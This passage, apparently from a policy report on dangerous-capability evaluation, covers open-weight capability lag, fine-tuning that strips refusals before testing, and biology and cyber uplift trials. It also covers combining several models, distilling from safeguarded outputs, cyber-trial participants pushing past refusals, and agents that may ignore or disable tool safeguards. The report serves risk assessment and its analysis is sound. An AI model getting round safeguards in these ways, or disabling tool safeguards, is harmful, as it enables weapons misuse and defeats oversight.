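| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated corporate network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

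Other estimates are similar. According to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, the research group Epoch AI put the lag in general capabilities at about four months since January 2026, though it used a generous definition of catching up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models in cyber and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation, so there were no refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

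None of these figures measures danger, because a model four months behind another could be harmless or dangerous, depending on how dangerous the leading model is. AISI's result also covers only cyber capabilities, tested on simulated networks without active defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A team that fine-tuned them might find a smaller gap.

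The lag between closed and open models can also be measured only after an open model has caught up. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The open model GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a model from February. If an open model first matches Mythos Preview in December, that lag will be eight months, however short the previous one was. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

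### Whether to train models in dangerous subjects

Few people would defend testing a model that refuses the questions. The harder choice is whether testers should routinely add skill as well.

The main argument for fine-tuning a model before testing it is that a determined attacker with the weights can do the same, and so won't use the released version. Training the model in the dangerous subject also lets testers measure how much such training adds, which they would otherwise have to guess. If the weights will be public, the developer's only chance to find this out in time is before release. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release.

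Cost is a serious objection to this testing, especially for smaller developers. For its study, OpenAI needed expert-made biology data, purpose-built training environments and its own reinforcement learning system. It also assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which is of the same order as the cost of the original training run. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, or $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Anthropic's 2023 limit of 1% of training cost would have allowed about $42,000.

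Wallace and colleagues note that building some of the datasets took more expertise than a novice would have, which makes the attacker look unrealistic, at least for a threshold about novices. But the person who trains the model needn't be the person who misuses it. If the weights are public, a skilled team can fine-tune the model once and novices can download the result. With a closed model, someone would first have to steal the weights or get the training past the provider's monitoring, so a test that assumes a well-resourced attacker is a less useful guide.

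Another objection is that testing creates a security risk. A successful test produces a model that has dangerous capabilities and does not refuse to use them, and anyone who stole it would not have to do the fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions. Developers can restrict access to such models and delete them after testing, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. However, if modest training makes a model too dangerous to store, the developer needs to know, because anyone who stole the original could do the same training.

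The results can also be misleading. Training on tasks that resemble the test may raise the score more than it raises the ability to do real laboratory work. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI trained its model on material closer to the protocol test. The model still fell short of the experts, which strengthens the negative result, but a pass would have been harder to interpret. Failure isn't conclusive either, because Wallace and colleagues had limited data, used simple scaffolds, and didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

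These objections justify limiting tests that train a model in dangerous subjects, but not abandoning them everywhere. Developers should run them routinely before publishing the weights of a model near the frontier or offering fine-tuning for it. For other closed models, occasional studies could estimate how much this training improves dangerous capabilities and set a safety margin for the versions between studies. Developers would need a separate estimate for each subject, because in OpenAI's study the same approach produced a large gain on some biology tests and almost none in hacking. They would also have to renew the estimates as models change.

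## Measuring how much a model helps people

Most thresholds for biological weapons depend on whether a novice can do more with a model's help. Researchers can measure this directly with an uplift trial, in which they give a model to one group of people, withhold it from another, and compare how many in each group complete the same task. The model's own test scores don't measure how much it helps a novice, even after fine-tuning.

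### How a trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and only 18% came from outside science and engineering. Many therefore fit OpenAI's description of a novice as someone with a basic relevant background.

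An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with the internet only. If participants had chosen their own group, those who picked the models might have been more skilled or more motivated. Random assignment spreads such differences across both groups, including differences that nobody measured.

The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group.

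Researchers can't ethically ask people to make a weapon, so they use proxy tasks. Hong and colleagues set five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. Few studies have checked whether a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, which Vaccaro and colleagues want shown before anyone draws conclusions about the dangerous task.

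The team registered its main outcome before the trial began. Registration stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the most striking one. To succeed, a participant had to complete all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The team relaxed the standard for virus production after the sessions ended, but before it knew which results came from which group.

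Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people who scored their work did not. Two couriers, who took no part in the scoring, collected samples labelled with codes and mixed the two groups' samples together. Otherwise, a scorer who expected the models to help might have judged borderline samples from the chatbot group more leniently.

It is harder to keep a comparison group away from AI than from a trial drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, points out that people in the group can use a commercial chatbot at home, or pick up AI advice from a participant who has one. In the Boston trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI for study help. Leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions.

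### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet-only rate or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

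The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But that comparison is weaker evidence because it drops everyone who left early, and having a model may have affected who left.

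Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, using a statistical analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas compounding the single-task estimate over three tasks would give about 2.9 (1.42³).

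Models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of assembling DNA.

These results surprised people. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. A note by one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026) reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat afterwards.

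### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With the conventional 5% standard for significance, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 430 people in each group. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and brings the number down to about 340. They had 76 and 77.

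The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. Because only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

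A larger trial would cost more and take longer. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the AI companies released four new frontier models during it. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 participants would cost $10.7 million, though the true figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

Whether the trial was too small depends on the smallest uplift that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 33% at that power requires about 53 people in each group, so the Boston trial was big enough by their standard. Its confidence interval rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Since the company frameworks give no figure for "significant" help, readers could accept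 the trial's results and still disagree about whether they were reassuring.

Vaccaro and colleagues also object to using "no significant difference" to claim safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers set a limit in advance and then check whether the data exclude any effect beyond it. The Boston result would have passed with a limit of threefold uplift but failed with a limit of twofold. The p-value of 0.759 for the main result can't rule out a meaningful effect. It means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time, not that there is a 76% chance that models don't help.

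The null result supports only the narrow claim that ordinary chatbots of mid-2025 did not multiply novices' success fivefold in 156 hours of work in a ready-made laboratory. Some thresholds allow attackers far longer. The Frontier Model Forum records that in May 2025 Anthropic assessed its threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds by assuming that attackers had funding and up to a year. The trial also tested help to non-experts without specialised scaffolds or fine-tuned models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case or as an estimate of what such additions could do.

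In another respect, the trial was easier than a real attack would be, because the novices didn't have to obtain equipment or materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

Some researchers would give up on statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on developing a small laboratory pilot, argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It says regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer and learn more from a detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour. But a company with a capability threshold does need a yes or no, to determine whether it must add safeguards. A description can still explain a trial's result, and the transcripts from Boston were very useful for this.

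### Which tools the comparison group has

OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Meta with today's tools minus general-purpose AI, and anyone interested in marginal risk with everything available now, including rival models. Besides the measured uplift, this choice changes how large a trial has to be to detect it. Suppose 20% of novices complete a task with a new model:

| Invented baseline | Success with the baseline | Uplift | People needed per group (80% power) |
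|---|---|---|---|
| The internet of 2021 | 5% | 15 points (4-fold) | About 70 |
| Today's internet without AI | 8% | 12 points (2.5-fold) | About 130 |
| Today's other AI models | 16% | 4 points (1.25-fold) | About 1,440 |

The new model is the same in every row. A trial about the size of the one in Boston could detect its uplift over the internet of 2021, but detecting its uplift over rival models would take nearly 2,900 people. A company that compares its model with current rivals will therefore almost always get a null result from a trial of realistic size, even when the model adds something.

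The comparison group in the Boston trial had the internet of 2025 with chatbots blocked, which matches Meta's baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the internet of 2021, which no one can fully recreate. If useful videos and guides have appeared since then, uplift against OpenAI's baseline would be somewhat larger than the trial measured. The trial can't be used to estimate marginal risk, because no group was limited to older or rival models.

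It is getting harder to maintain a comparison group that doesn't use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI and that AI-written material is spreading across the web. Researchers can block AI summaries in search results, as Hong and colleagues did, but they can't easily remove every web page written with a chatbot. As these pages accumulate, the comparison group may perform better and the measured uplift may shrink, even though no model has become less capable.

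### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people attributed the Boston result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from doing laboratory work and is hard to put into words. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says that knowing why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix the problem next time, is an essential skill that a textbook alone can't teach. If that is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not help novices much. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

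Some of the trial's evidence suggests that tacit knowledge matters. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Participants with models also lost confidence in them between weeks two and eight, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which examined the transcripts and notebooks more closely and concentrated on the DNA task. Before the hands-on part, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them. A chatbot should be good at this kind of computational problem.

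In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials, and only 12 went on to succeed. That looks like a failure of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were correct, and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had actually used in their last attempt, only 29 had the right pieces and the right method:

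| How the 12 successes are counted | People who could have succeeded | Hands-on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding | 56 | 21% |
| Recoding from the notebooks | 29 | 41% |

Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, told the journalists that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. For a rough upper estimate, suppose a better model had steered all 60 people who requested materials to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If success on the whole workflow had risen in the same proportion, the main result would have gone from 5.2% to nearly 11%, and the trial would most likely have been too small to detect the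 increase.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. Both improvements matter for novices, who often don't know how to ask. The researchers conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but novices need more than correct advice, and nobody has yet repeated the trial with the newer models.

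The cell-growing task is further evidence that tacit knowledge isn't a large barrier. Experts had expected the task to be hard, since people normally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor, but over half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Hands-on skill still matters, because most people failed even with the right pieces and method. But the trial is poor evidence that this barrier will hold as models improve, because about half of those who requested materials for the DNA task went wrong before hands-on skill could have mattered.

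### Written plans and computer tasks

Most earlier studies asked people to write plans or find information. The two best known, both from 2024 and summarised by Gupta and colleagues, are now only of historical interest because the models they tested are so old. RAND compared 15 teams, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well, and found no significant uplift (p = 0.64). OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of 100 participants (50 experts and 50 students) and found at most a mild benefit, which wasn't statistically significant.

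In 2025, Anthropic found more uplift when it asked people to draw up plans for acquiring biological weapons. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. An eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic that year found no evidence of uplift, but a study that small could have detected only a very large effect.

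Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could consult several models. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The ratio of accuracies is about 3.5. The two ratios are close when success is rare and diverge as it becomes more common, so comparing 4.16 with the 1.4 from the laboratory exaggerates the difference.

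On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists without AI averaged 22.2%. Assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But on most tests, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with its help. In molecular biology, for instance, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%. A company that tests only the model would often overestimate what a novice can do with its help.

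Models made no difference on one long virology task, where people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given all participants the paper the task was based on, which removed much of the searching that a model could have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The study's design has other weaknesses. Ten of the participants did most of the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order instead of a random one.

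The measured benefit of a model can differ between plans, computer tasks and laboratory work even when the model gives the same help in all three. A plan or a quiz earns partial credit, but an experiment with one wrong step may produce nothing. Suppose a project has ten independent planning decisions, and a novice gets each one right 80% of the time with the internet and 90% of the time with a model. At one point per decision, the average score rises from 8 to 9, but the chance of getting all ten right more than triples, from 11% to 35%.

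If the project also requires a hands-on step that only one novice in ten can do, with or without a model, then the model raises success on the whole project from 1.1% to 3.5%. The ratio is the same as before, but detecting it would take about 600 people per group instead of about 43. A laboratory trial can therefore return a null result while a planning study of the same model finds a clear effect, without either being wrong.

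People also have to know what to ask and recognise good advice. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, with the right technical terms and the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, and has no list of answers to choose from. Even on Zhang's tests, people who used models and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of what was going wrong. But there was no sign that heavier use of the models led to more success in growing cells.

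For a threshold about making a weapon, laboratory studies deserve the most weight because participants face obstacles that plans and quizzes leave out. Planning studies are better at detecting an early improvement in a model. If a new model's plans improve sharply, an older model's null result in the laboratory is not a good reason for a company to dismiss the improvement.

### Trials of cyberattacks

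Novices can attempt a simulated cyberattack entirely on a computer, without hands-on laboratory skill, but the largest trial still found little clear uplift. AISI commissioned RAND to run the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three chains of attack, and that half of the participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

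Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, models raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seem to have given people the basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Participants in Boston similarly got further with AI but didn't finish more often.

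The cyber trial left the models' safeguards on. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get past them. The trial therefore measured a product with its safeguards, not the model's underlying ability. Safeguards got in the way much less in Zhang's biology study, where about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting around them.

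Help in a chat window may also be the wrong thing to measure. If an agent can carry out the attack itself, the user's skill matters much less, so a null result for people who chat with a model is weak evidence about people who let an agent do the work. In the companion report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive operations. They conclude that AI capabilities have outgrown the simpler test settings, and that future tests will probably need live defenders who can detect and block an attack.

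### Help to trained teams

A trial with novices can also miss help to people who are already dangerous. Skilled users know less often need a model for basic facts, but they can reject its mistakes. Suppose a project depends on five decisions, and a model gives the right advice on each 70% of the time:

| Invented user | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
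| Novice, right 40% of the time alone, who follows all the model's advice | 1% | 17% | 16 points | About 16 |
| Expert, right 80% of the time alone, who corrects two-thirds of the model's mistakes | 33% | 59% | 26 points | 1.8 |

The novice gains far more when the gain is measured by the ratio, but the expert gains more from the same imperfect model when it is measured by the difference. There are fewer experts than novices, but each attempt by an expert starts with a much better chance of success.

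The evidence is mixed. In the cyber trial, novices gained more on the one chain that people could finish. In biology, Anthropic reported that when people with doctorates wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, their plans scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with similar participants, average scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, although none of the plans was fully workable. Both biology trials were written exercises, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained biologists with and without AI.

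Such a trial would be much harder to run. METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define for research nobody has done before, and that the work needs stricter oversight because it could produce something dangerous. Scorers can check whether a novice completed a known procedure, but they might have to judge a new weapon design without testing it, because the test could be dangerous.

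Companies also agree less about help to experts. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled people. Microsoft's framework goes unusually far in counting help to experts, rating a model as medium risk if it gives some assistance to someone with a relevant doctorate who is developing a known weapon. Many other definitions count help to experts only when the weapon is new or especially dangerous. Under those definitions, a model could help a trained team make a known weapon faster or more reliably and still stay below every threshold, and a trial with novices would not reveal that help.

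## Help that passes through several models or small steps

Participants in the Boston laboratory trial could use models from three companies. If they had done much better than the comparison group, the result alone would not have shown which company's model had helped. But company thresholds mostly apply to one model at a time. A test of one model can miss help when people divide the work among several models, when someone trains one model on another's answers, or when a general model operates specialised biological or chemical software.

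### Dividing the work among models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that combining models produced harmful material, such as malicious code and manipulative posts, at much higher rates than using either model alone. Those models are now old, but the paper describes its results as a lower bound because better ways of combining models would probably increase misuse.

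The paper questions a common argument for releasing models, that the strongest ones refuse harmful tasks and the weaker ones can't do them. A capability threshold based on underlying ability can still work, because testing the strong model with refusals removed would show what it can do.

If several models together have a dangerous ability but no single model has all of it, even perfect elicitation of each model would find nothing above the threshold.

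Many small requests to a single model raise a similar problem for safeguards. Testers who ask only openly dangerous questions learn how often the model refuses them, but not how much help a user could get from a long series of ordinary questions.

### Training one model on another's answers

Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of large ones. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that an open model trained on a frontier model's harmless-looking answers can gain some of the frontier model's scientific ability and apply it to dangerous tasks.

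The frontier model's developer can still measure its model's ability correctly, but a record of harmless answers no longer proves that the model gave no dangerous help. The open model's developer may have fine-tuned its model thoroughly before release, but a stronger model released a year later could supply better training data than the developer had.

### Agents that operate biological tools

Biological design tools are specialised programs that can predict a protein's structure or propose changes to it. Many are AI models trained on biological data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Researchers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

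Some of these tools carry risks of their own. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced ones and rated 13 Red and 15 Amber, about half of the total, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. But running one usually takes training in both biology and computing, so even a Red-rated tool is usually of little use to someone without that training.

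Biosecurity researchers at first treated language models and biological tools as separate risks. Language models would "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices, and biological tools would "raise the ceiling" for experts. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify harmful biological tools or build new ones, which makes the two risks harder to separate.

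Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested seven language-model agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). Many scored around 80% when asked which tool would perform a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could operate the two tools in the study, but not consistently, and they often failed by mishandling data. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help. Lee and colleagues conclude that even a knowledgeable user may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. Testers face the same difficulty, so a test that uses one set of instructions may underestimate what an agent can do.

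Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a study first presented in 2025, covered a whole design project on a computer. They divided it into eight steps and ran 15 models ten times on each. Seven models refused everything. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on every step. It did so every time on four steps, and in 60%, 50%, 30% and 30% of runs on the others. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying these rates to estimate success on the whole project:

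1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about 3%

This estimate is very rough. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The test was also easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers had installed the tools and supplied correct answers from earlier steps where a model needed them. But a real user could repeat a failed step. With three independent tries at each step, the same rates give about a 35% chance of completing the whole project, provided the user can tell when a step has succeeded. That is hard to tell in protein design, where the final proof comes only in the laboratory.

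Eleven experts attempted the planning task and two of the steps without AI. They averaged 0.55 out of 1 for planning, compared with 0.88 for each of the two best models. When running a design tool, they averaged 0.86, level with Claude Sonnet 4 and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 0.76. The experts' and models' strengths look complementary, but the study didn't pair people with models, so it didn't measure uplift.

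*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that biosecurity tests should together cover the steps of a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate success on the whole path. On each of its three laboratory-related tasks, every model that didn't refuse outright beat the median expert. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because the experts had to write code for work they would normally do by hand or with dedicated design software. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says AI is expanding access to some steps but doesn't yet automate the whole path.

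None of these studies isolates how much the tools add. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by having 15 models propose changes to proteins with and without biological tools. They scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything dangerous. The share of proposals that fell in the most hazardous tenth of the measured changes was 21.4% without tools and 23.5% with them, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

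The tools added only 2.1 percentage points to scores that were already 11.4 points above chance, though Wang and colleagues describe this as a significant amplification of risk. Models that started lower tended to gain more, and two did slightly worse with the tools. Some of the gain may have come from the extra rounds of revision that models got along with the tools, and the comparison meant to separate the two effects was too noisy to use. The study may also understate what the models can do, since the researchers set them to low reasoning effort wherever the developer allowed it.

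All of this is still mostly work at a computer. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents are good at coordinating work and controlling automated equipment but struggle with hands-on laboratory skills and unclear physical results. It therefore treats well-funded groups with access to automated laboratories as a greater concern than novices in general. If that is right, a trial with novices could show little uplift from a combination that greatly helps a better-equipped group.

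### Two models and five steps

Two models together can raise a user's chance of success far more than either would alone. In an invented example, a task has five independent steps that must all succeed, and a user without AI has a 50% chance on each. Model A raises the chance to 80% on two of the steps, and model B does the same on the other three.

| Invented case | Calculation | Success on the whole task | Gain over no AI | Ratio to no AI |
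|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5^5 | 3.1% | – | – |
| Model A only | 0.8^2 × 0.5^3 | 8.0% | 4.9 points | 2.6 |
| Model B only | 0.5^2 × 0.8^3 | 12.8% | 9.7 points | 4.1 |
| Both models | 0.8^5 | 32.8% | 29.6 points | 10.5 |

Model A alone produces about a sixth of the joint gain, and model B alone produces about a third. The remaining half, roughly 15 points, appears only when the user has both. With only one model, the project often fails at a step that model doesn't help with, so the improvements to other steps are wasted.

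There is no single correct way to divide the 29.6 points between A and B. If A comes out first, it adds 4.9 points and B then adds 24.8. If B comes out first, it adds 9.7 and A then adds 20.0. A's contribution is four times as large when it comes out second, though the models are the same. The Shapley value, a standard compromise from game theory, averages each model's contribution over the possible orders, giving A 12.4 points and B 17.2. This is a reasonable convention, but the averages don't match what the models added in either order.

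Ratios give each model the same effect in either order only if the models help with different steps. Here they do, so A multiplies the chance of success by 2.56 and B by about 4.1, whichever comes first. If both raised the same step to 80%, whichever came second would add nothing there. The ratios also don't show how many of the extra successes are due to each model.

They can also hide the danger. Suppose a framework's threshold for a significant increase were fivefold, the figure Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example. Neither A nor B would reach it alone. B wouldn't reach it even if A were already part of the baseline, because going from 8.0% to 32.8% is only a 4.1-fold increase. Both companies could test honestly and stay below the threshold while users went from 3% to 33%. To detect the tenfold increase, someone would have to test the two models together and compare the result with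 a baseline that included neither.

### Who should answer for the joint effect

One position is that each developer should be responsible for the joint effects it can foresee. Combining a general agent with well-known biological tools is a foreseeable use. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says such combinations may create capabilities that aren't readily apparent when either part is tested alone, and it recommends evaluating both together. It also warns that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. Some of the safeguarding therefore falls to the agent's developer, who can see which tools the agent calls and what it does with them.

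The opposing position is that a developer should answer only for what its own model adds, because it doesn't control the other models or tools and can't test combinations with products that don't exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum accepts part of this argument. It says that "no single entity" can manage these risks alone, and that agent developers aren't in a position to monitor the whole range of biological tools.

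OpenAI applied parts of both standards to gpt-oss. It took responsibility for what others could do with the model by fine-tuning it as an attacker might. But when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models, it considered only what gpt-oss added.

The narrower position is more persuasive when substitutes exist. Suppose a free model, C, already raises the success rate on each of A's two steps to 75%. A user with B and C would succeed 28.8% of the time, so replacing C with A adds only 4 percentage points. A's developer can fairly say that withholding A would change little. But C's developer can say the same once A is available, and if there are enough similar models, this reasoning leaves no developer responsible for most of the gain.

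The broader position can go too far. If a developer had to answer for every combination its model could take part in, a model that only tidied up a data file might count as dangerous because it was used with a dangerous design tool. Definitions therefore need some test of contribution. California's exclusion for harm in combination with other software depends on whether the model's contribution was "material". Both models would plausibly pass that test in the five-step example, since removing A cuts success from 33% to 13% and removing B cuts it to 8%.

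The difficulty of dividing credit matters less for a capability threshold than for a court splitting damages between two companies. The court needs shares that add up to the whole, but a threshold only determines who must add safeguards, and both companies can be required to add them because of the same 29.6 points.

On balance, the foreseeability standard is better for existing combinations that people are likely to use. A developer can test its agent with widely used biological tools before release, and academic and nonprofit teams have been able to afford such tests. For models that don't exist yet, a developer can reasonably be expected only to leave a safety margin and to test again when an important new model or tool to combine it with appears. This puts more of the work on whoever releases second. If A came first, that may seem unfair to B's developer, but only B's developer can test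 the pair before it becomes available. A's developer can still add safeguards afterwards if it kept the weights private, but if it published them, B's developer has the last chance to prevent the combination.

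## Whether published tests match the definitions and recorded misuse

A company can promise to test its models with tools, fine-tuning or other models, but outsiders mostly learn what it did from a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. Seven questions help a reader check whether the tests in a card counted the forms of help in the company's definition:

1. Which version of the model did the testers use?
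2. Had they removed its refusals?
3. What scaffold and tools did it have?
4. What was its budget, in tokens, hours or attempts?
5. Did anyone fine-tune it for the dangerous task?
6. Did people use the model during the test, and how skilled were they?
7. What result would have changed the company's verdict?

A company may have done work that it left out of its card, perhaps for security reasons. Readers should therefore distinguish between work the company reports, work it doesn't mention, and work it says it didn't do.

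### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers similar topics in 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat the test concerns, the scores that would show the capability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer |
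| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, how the team wrote and checked the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to bring out the model's ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
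| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group was and how it did, or why there was none and what replaced it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts for later models, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

STREAM gives full credit on scores only if a company states which results would count as evidence for or against the capability, and whether it set those criteria before running the test. Its example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill.

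STREAM does not cover the sixth question on the checklist. In its human baseline, people take the test without help from the model, and STREAM warns that its criteria aren't sufficient for uplift studies.

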